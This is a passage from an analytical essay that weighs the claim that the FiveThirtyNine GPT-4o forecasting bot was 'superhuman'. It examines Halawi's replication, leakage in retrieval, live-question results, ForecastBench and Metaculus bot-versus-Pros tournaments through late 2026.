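Halawi's questions were probably harder for the crowd too. The crowd scored about the same on them as in his earlier study, where it had been less accurate than on the Center's questions. A good forecaster can pull further ahead of a mediocre one on harder questions, so the new result doesn't prove that the Center miscounted. The bot might have kept up with the crowd on easy questions and fallen behind on difficult ones, but in that case it did not match the crowd in general.

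Could the gap be luck? With 324 questions, the standard error of the average gap is the typical spread of the gap from question to question, divided by 18. For 0.054 to lie within two standard errors of zero, that spread would have to be about 0.49. The bot and the crowd would need to be nearly certain of opposite outcomes on about a quarter of the questions, which is hard to believe. (Questions about related events would weaken this calculation somewhat.)

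A difference in processing might also have contributed to the gap. The Center had applied Platt scaling to its forecasts, and Halawi's short description doesn't mention it. But rescaling can only remove the part of the penalty that comes from percentages being systematically too high, too low or too close to 50%. For that part to account for the whole 0.054 gap, the bot's percentages would have to miss the true frequencies by about 23 points (root mean square). Leaving out the scaling could have worsened the bot's score, but probably not by that much.

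Halawi kept the Center's retrieval, so later information could still have reached the bot through the articles in his test, and its score without leaks may be worse than 0.195. But if leaky searches alone had lifted the bot to the crowd's level on the Center's questions, they should have helped on Halawi's too. He used different questions, which all opened after November 2023, so every forecast date fell at least a month after GPT-4o's stated cutoff. GPT-4o's memory of late 2023 may therefore have improved the original score, though the Center's easier questions may have mattered more, and Halawi's figures can't separate the two effects.

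The replication has limits. Halawi published it as a thread on X, and he had built a competing system that would look less impressive if a much simpler bot had matched the crowd. But he knew the task well, and FutureSearch, which competed with both teams, judged his February study by far the best of the four papers it examined. FutureSearch's critique and Astral Codex Ten both cited the bot's failure on new questions, but they relied on Halawi's result and added no tests of their own. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of his run. Although it is a single informal test, it is stronger evidence than the Center's on whether the bot could match the crowd, because it had nearly twice as many questions and the gap between them was too wide to be due to chance.

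### The authors' replies

The authors seem to have answered mainly on Manifold, under the market on whether anyone would find "substantive issues" with their claim before 2025. One of them said he had been more rigorous about removing false positives than the commenters implied, presumably meaning articles that had wrongly passed the date check. Habryka's correction and the filter that Paleka and colleagues describe partly support him. Critics who assumed that the Center had relied only on Google's date setting were wrong, but they could hardly have known, because the technical report mentions no other protection. The physicist remarked that it would have been great to have these details in the report in the first place.

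According to the physicist, Hendrycks also defended the word "superhuman" on Manifold and answered several other criticisms. Phan and colleagues had likewise written, "We do not think AI forecasting is overall subhuman." But whether "superhuman" is the right word for a bot that matches the crowd matters only if the bot does match it. None of the replies that critics relayed explains why the bot did so much worse on Halawi's questions.

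Hendrycks also appealed to the work's impact. The physicist replied that by that standard horoscopes would be the best forecasting tool on Earth, since they have so many satisfied customers. The joke is a little unfair, since a free public bot can be useful without being as good as Metaculus. But the critics were disputing the claim that the bot was "superhuman", not its usefulness. The Center could have tested that claim fairly by entering Metaculus's tournament for bots, as a Metaculus employee invited Hendrycks to do.

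The Manifold traders sided with the critics. A comment under *AI forecasting bots incoming* said the market was very liquid by the site's standards and put a high probability on the paper having flaws. The traders' view adds little evidence, because they were reading the same objections as everyone else, and "substantive issues" could mean anything from a report short on detail to a false result.

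Readers also disagreed about how quickly the authors should respond. One was annoyed that Hendrycks had left his X thread up after the first objections, and feared it would damage the reputation of AI safety generally. Another thought the public criticism had worked better and faster than peer review usually does. They said researchers should not have to change their minds within 24 hours, suggested one to two weeks for a first response, and expected some form of retraction if Hendrycks turned out to be wrong.

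On 30 June 2026, almost 22 months after the announcement, Phan and colleagues' page on the Center's website still called FiveThirtyNine "a superhuman AI forecasting bot" and gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o's training data. The page had no correction and did not mention Halawi's result.

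## Tests on unresolved questions from late 2024 to December 2026

The simplest way to prevent leakage is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Articles, search rankings and training data then can't reflect the outcome, though a bot may still find and copy the crowd's forecast.

Metaculus was already testing bots on unresolved questions when the Center announced FiveThirtyNine. A Metaculus employee invited Hendrycks to enter the bot and offered to pay for its use of OpenAI's models. The employee doubted that a bot with a single prompt could compete, "given everyone's attempts so far", but hoped to be proved wrong. The Center does not appear to have accepted, so very few of the bot's live forecasts are on record.

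### Ten forecasts from September 2024

Five of the computational physicist's ten near-deadline questions of 16 September 2024 came from Manifold and five from Metaculus. Some were reworded to make them unambiguous. All ten outcomes were still unknown. The first five rows below are the Manifold questions.

| Question | Outcome | FiveThirtyNine | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Carter reaches 100 | Yes | 35% | 95% |
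| US Federal Reserve cuts rates by more than 0.25 points in September | Yes | 15% | 52% |
| Joe Biden impeached in his first term | No | 7% | 1.4% |
| Manchester City top of the Premier League on 1 October | No | 85% | 82% |
| Vance and Walz shake hands at their debate | Yes | 65% | 83% |
| Dollar closes at €0.935 or more before October | No | 65% | 1% |
| US declares an mpox emergency before October | No | 20% | 5% |
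| Military deaths in a conflict between China and the US, Taiwan, Japan or the Philippines before October | No | 30% | 1% |
| SB 1047 passed and signed before October | No | 75% | 50% |
| Russia bans YouTube completely before October | No | 60% | 2% |

The bot's average Brier score on these questions was 0.35, worse than answering 50% every time. The platforms' average was 0.12. The platforms did better on all ten questions, though only barely on Manchester City, which Liverpool had overtaken by 1 October. FiveThirtyNine put the chance of SB 1047 becoming law by the deadline at 75%, but the governor vetoed it on 29 September.

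The test had only ten questions, and a critic chose them. The physicist could not have selected them by outcome but did see both sets of forecasts before publishing, and a bot will usually look bad on questions where it disagrees with a good crowd. Phan and colleagues had also warned that the bot did poorly on questions close to resolving. It scored 0.195 on the far larger set in Halawi's replication, so 0.35 is probably a poor estimate of its general accuracy.

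In these errors, the bot often ignored how little time was left. The dollar was at about €0.90 and would have had to rise almost 4% in two weeks. Carter was two weeks from his birthday, and the bot's forecast stayed at 35% even when the physicist told it the date and that Carter was alive.

### GPT-4o on live questions

Metaculus's own bots give a better idea of what a program like FiveThirtyNine could do. Metaculus runs many of them with different language models but the same prompt of about 30 lines. They generally search for news, make five forecasts and submit a combination of them. In the prompt, Metaculus first asks the model how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes. These questions might have prevented several of the errors above.

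The version built on GPT-4o, FiveThirtyNine's base model, came fourth in Metaculus's bot tournament for the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter as the Center's announcement. A simple design was therefore not much of a disadvantage against other bots at the time, although matching the human crowd was much harder.

Metaculus measures the difference with a logarithmic score. If a question resolves "Yes", a bot's head-to-head score against a human forecaster is

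100 × ln(bot's probability / human's probability)

A negative score means that the humans did better. For example, if the bot said 60%, the human said 75% and the event happened, the bot would score −22. If both gave the same probability, it would score 0.

Metaculus's leaderboard of language models uses a skill score based on such differences, with GPT-4o set at zero. In the first half of 2026, Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* listed the Pros at 36.0, the crowd apparently at 22.4, and the best model listed, Claude Opus 4.5, at 19.5. A gap of 22.4 points means the GPT-4o bot typically gave the actual outcome about a fifth less probability than the crowd did.

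FiveThirtyNine used different prompts, and better prompts can help. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that good scaffolding (the prompts, searches and other machinery around a model) helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves. At Astral Codex Ten's rate of 0.9 points a month, that is about eight points, little more than a third of the gap between GPT-4o and the crowd. The estimate is only a rough guide because it comes from newer models and more elaborate bots, but to close the gap, FiveThirtyNine's two prompts would have had to help nearly three times as much as the scaffolding of the best bots a year later.

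This evidence is about a GPT-4o bot in 2024. Today's leading systems use much stronger models and do far more research, so even if they can forecast as well as the best people, that would not show that the Center's claim about its bot was right.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that issues 500 unresolved questions every two weeks. Half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and a program generates the other half from data series such as share prices and riot counts. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who took part in July 2024.

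In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. These scores are adjusted for difficulty because the superforecasters and the model had answered entirely different questions. If the trend continued, the models would catch up with the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

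On the market questions, GPT-4.5 could copy the market's own forecast, which was included in its prompt. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Its score on this half of the test was therefore roughly that of the market forecasts, which were usually about ten days out of date. Newer models that had been expected to do better ranked below it.

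External teams then entered their own systems. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the remaining gap between LLMs and superforecasters at 0.017 in January 2026. Entries from xAI and a company called Cassi tied for second place. Cassi's system made its own forecast, compared it with the market price and reconsidered if the two were far apart. This last step improved its score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap.

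By July the Forecasting Research Institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system had also become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute considers these the better test of judgement, since questions about data series mostly reward looking things up. The p-value for Cassi's overall score was 0.41, meaning that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results do not show a difference in accuracy, but they do not show that there is none either, so "likely" seems the right word in the title.

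The scores were closer still in the autumn. ForecastBench now also publishes an index on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economics columnist Harford (2026) gave scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. On Harford's explanation of the index, the gap between superforecasters and the best AI is less than 0.001 in Brier score.

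Some claims of parity still rest on questions that had already resolved when the system was tested. The AIA Forecaster, a 2025 system, scored 0.108 on two such rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better). FiveThirtyNine's lead over the crowd was similarly small, at 0.0934 to 0.0952, and without Platt scaling the bot trailed at 0.0999. The AIA Forecaster's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. They also tested it on 64 live markets, but acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus. Another system, OpenForecaster, uses an offline news archive instead of live search. This prevents leaks from edited pages and present-day rankings, but not from information the model learned in training.

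### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters and sells their forecasts, rejected the Institute's conclusion. Hatch pointed out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters' answers were two years old and that the new systems had not been tested on any of the same questions. He called for a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules for both. He wrote that Good Judgment had invited the leading AI companies to one and had received no reply.

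The superforecasters were predicting the events of their own time, so the age of their forecasts does not in itself make them worse. The weak point of the comparison is its adjustment for difficulty. ForecastBench measures a market question's difficulty by how badly the market did on it, so in effect it compares the superforecasters' margin over the markets of 2024 with an AI's margin over those of 2026. This is unfair to the AI if markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because bots now trade on them, and favors it if the newer questions come from thinner, less accurate markets. The Institute warns that the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time".

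Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in the 2024 exercise worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. This complaint is fair if the claim is about the superforecasting that clients buy. The company also thinks many of the market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

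Good Judgment's other complaint is that the Institute's July statement did not discuss whether the leading systems were forecasting for themselves or mostly following the market prices they could see. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI did as well as the market and by its own account relied heavily on market-based trackers. The distinction hardly matters for some purposes, because a good forecast is useful wherever it comes from, but it matters a lot for questions that no market covers, where an AI forecaster would be most valuable.

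Good Judgment has thin evidence that its superforecasters do better. It says they were 100% sure of a rate cut in September 2025 when the market was in the low 90s. At 92%, the market's Brier score would have been only 0.0064 worse than theirs. The company has an obvious commercial interest and is building AI forecasting tools itself.

The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026 and was still collecting human forecasts when Harford wrote. Good Judgment fears that another round run the same way would just go out of date again.

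### The best bots against the Pros

Metaculus's tournaments come closer to the contest Hatch wants. A team of ten Pros and a team of ten bots answer the same unresolved questions, about a hundred each season. Metaculus now picks the bots by their results on other questions in the tournament, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the questions it shares with the Pros. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes the median of each team's forecasts. The Pros have three days and can discuss the questions. The bots answer in the last hour and a half and cannot see the Pros' forecasts.

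| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less.

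The bots' apparent decline until the middle of 2025 is partly due to a change in the questions. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus later added numerical and multiple-choice ones, on which the Pros tended to have a larger lead. The intervals are also so wide that the bots' true level might have been about −15 throughout. On yes-or-no questions alone, the only kind that FiveThirtyNine was built for, the bots improved from −14.8 in Q2 2025 to −2.5 in spring 2026.

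The newest result is from the summer tournament, which Wilson (2026) published for Metaculus on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The interval in the table is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The gap shrank again, but the interval is wider than the spring one and includes a lead of several points for either side. The change from spring to summer was not significant either. The Pros have finished ahead in all six comparisons, but their last two leads could easily be due to luck. Good Judgment quoted Metaculus as saying that the Pros led every time "by a large margin", which is no longer true.

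The best individual humans still have an edge. In a joint ranking, Pros would have taken nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. The bots also vary greatly in quality, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08 against the Pros. The one-prompt design that had kept up with its rivals in 2024 was falling behind. The spring bot tournament was the first in which none of Metaculus's own simple bots reached the top ten.

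These results are the best data available on whether AI can match a team of excellent human forecasters on short-term questions, and they now show no clear difference between the two. They do not settle the argument about superforecasters, because the tournament questions resolve within a few months and Hatch insists that Pros are not the same as Good Judgment's certified forecasters.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, open to everyone. A bot from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He compares the Cups to exhibition matches,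 and luck plays a large part in them. When Astral Codex Ten compared the spring results with the summer standings in July, only two of the top ten humans from spring were on course to repeat their success.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, nevertheless concluded in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Cup. "Equal" is well supported, but "beat" goes further than the Institute, which had found its results more consistent with parity. Alexander was more cautious about conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The Institute had found about a year earlier that AIs did significantly worse on these, and the experts Alexander consulted thought AIs still trailed the top superforecasters.
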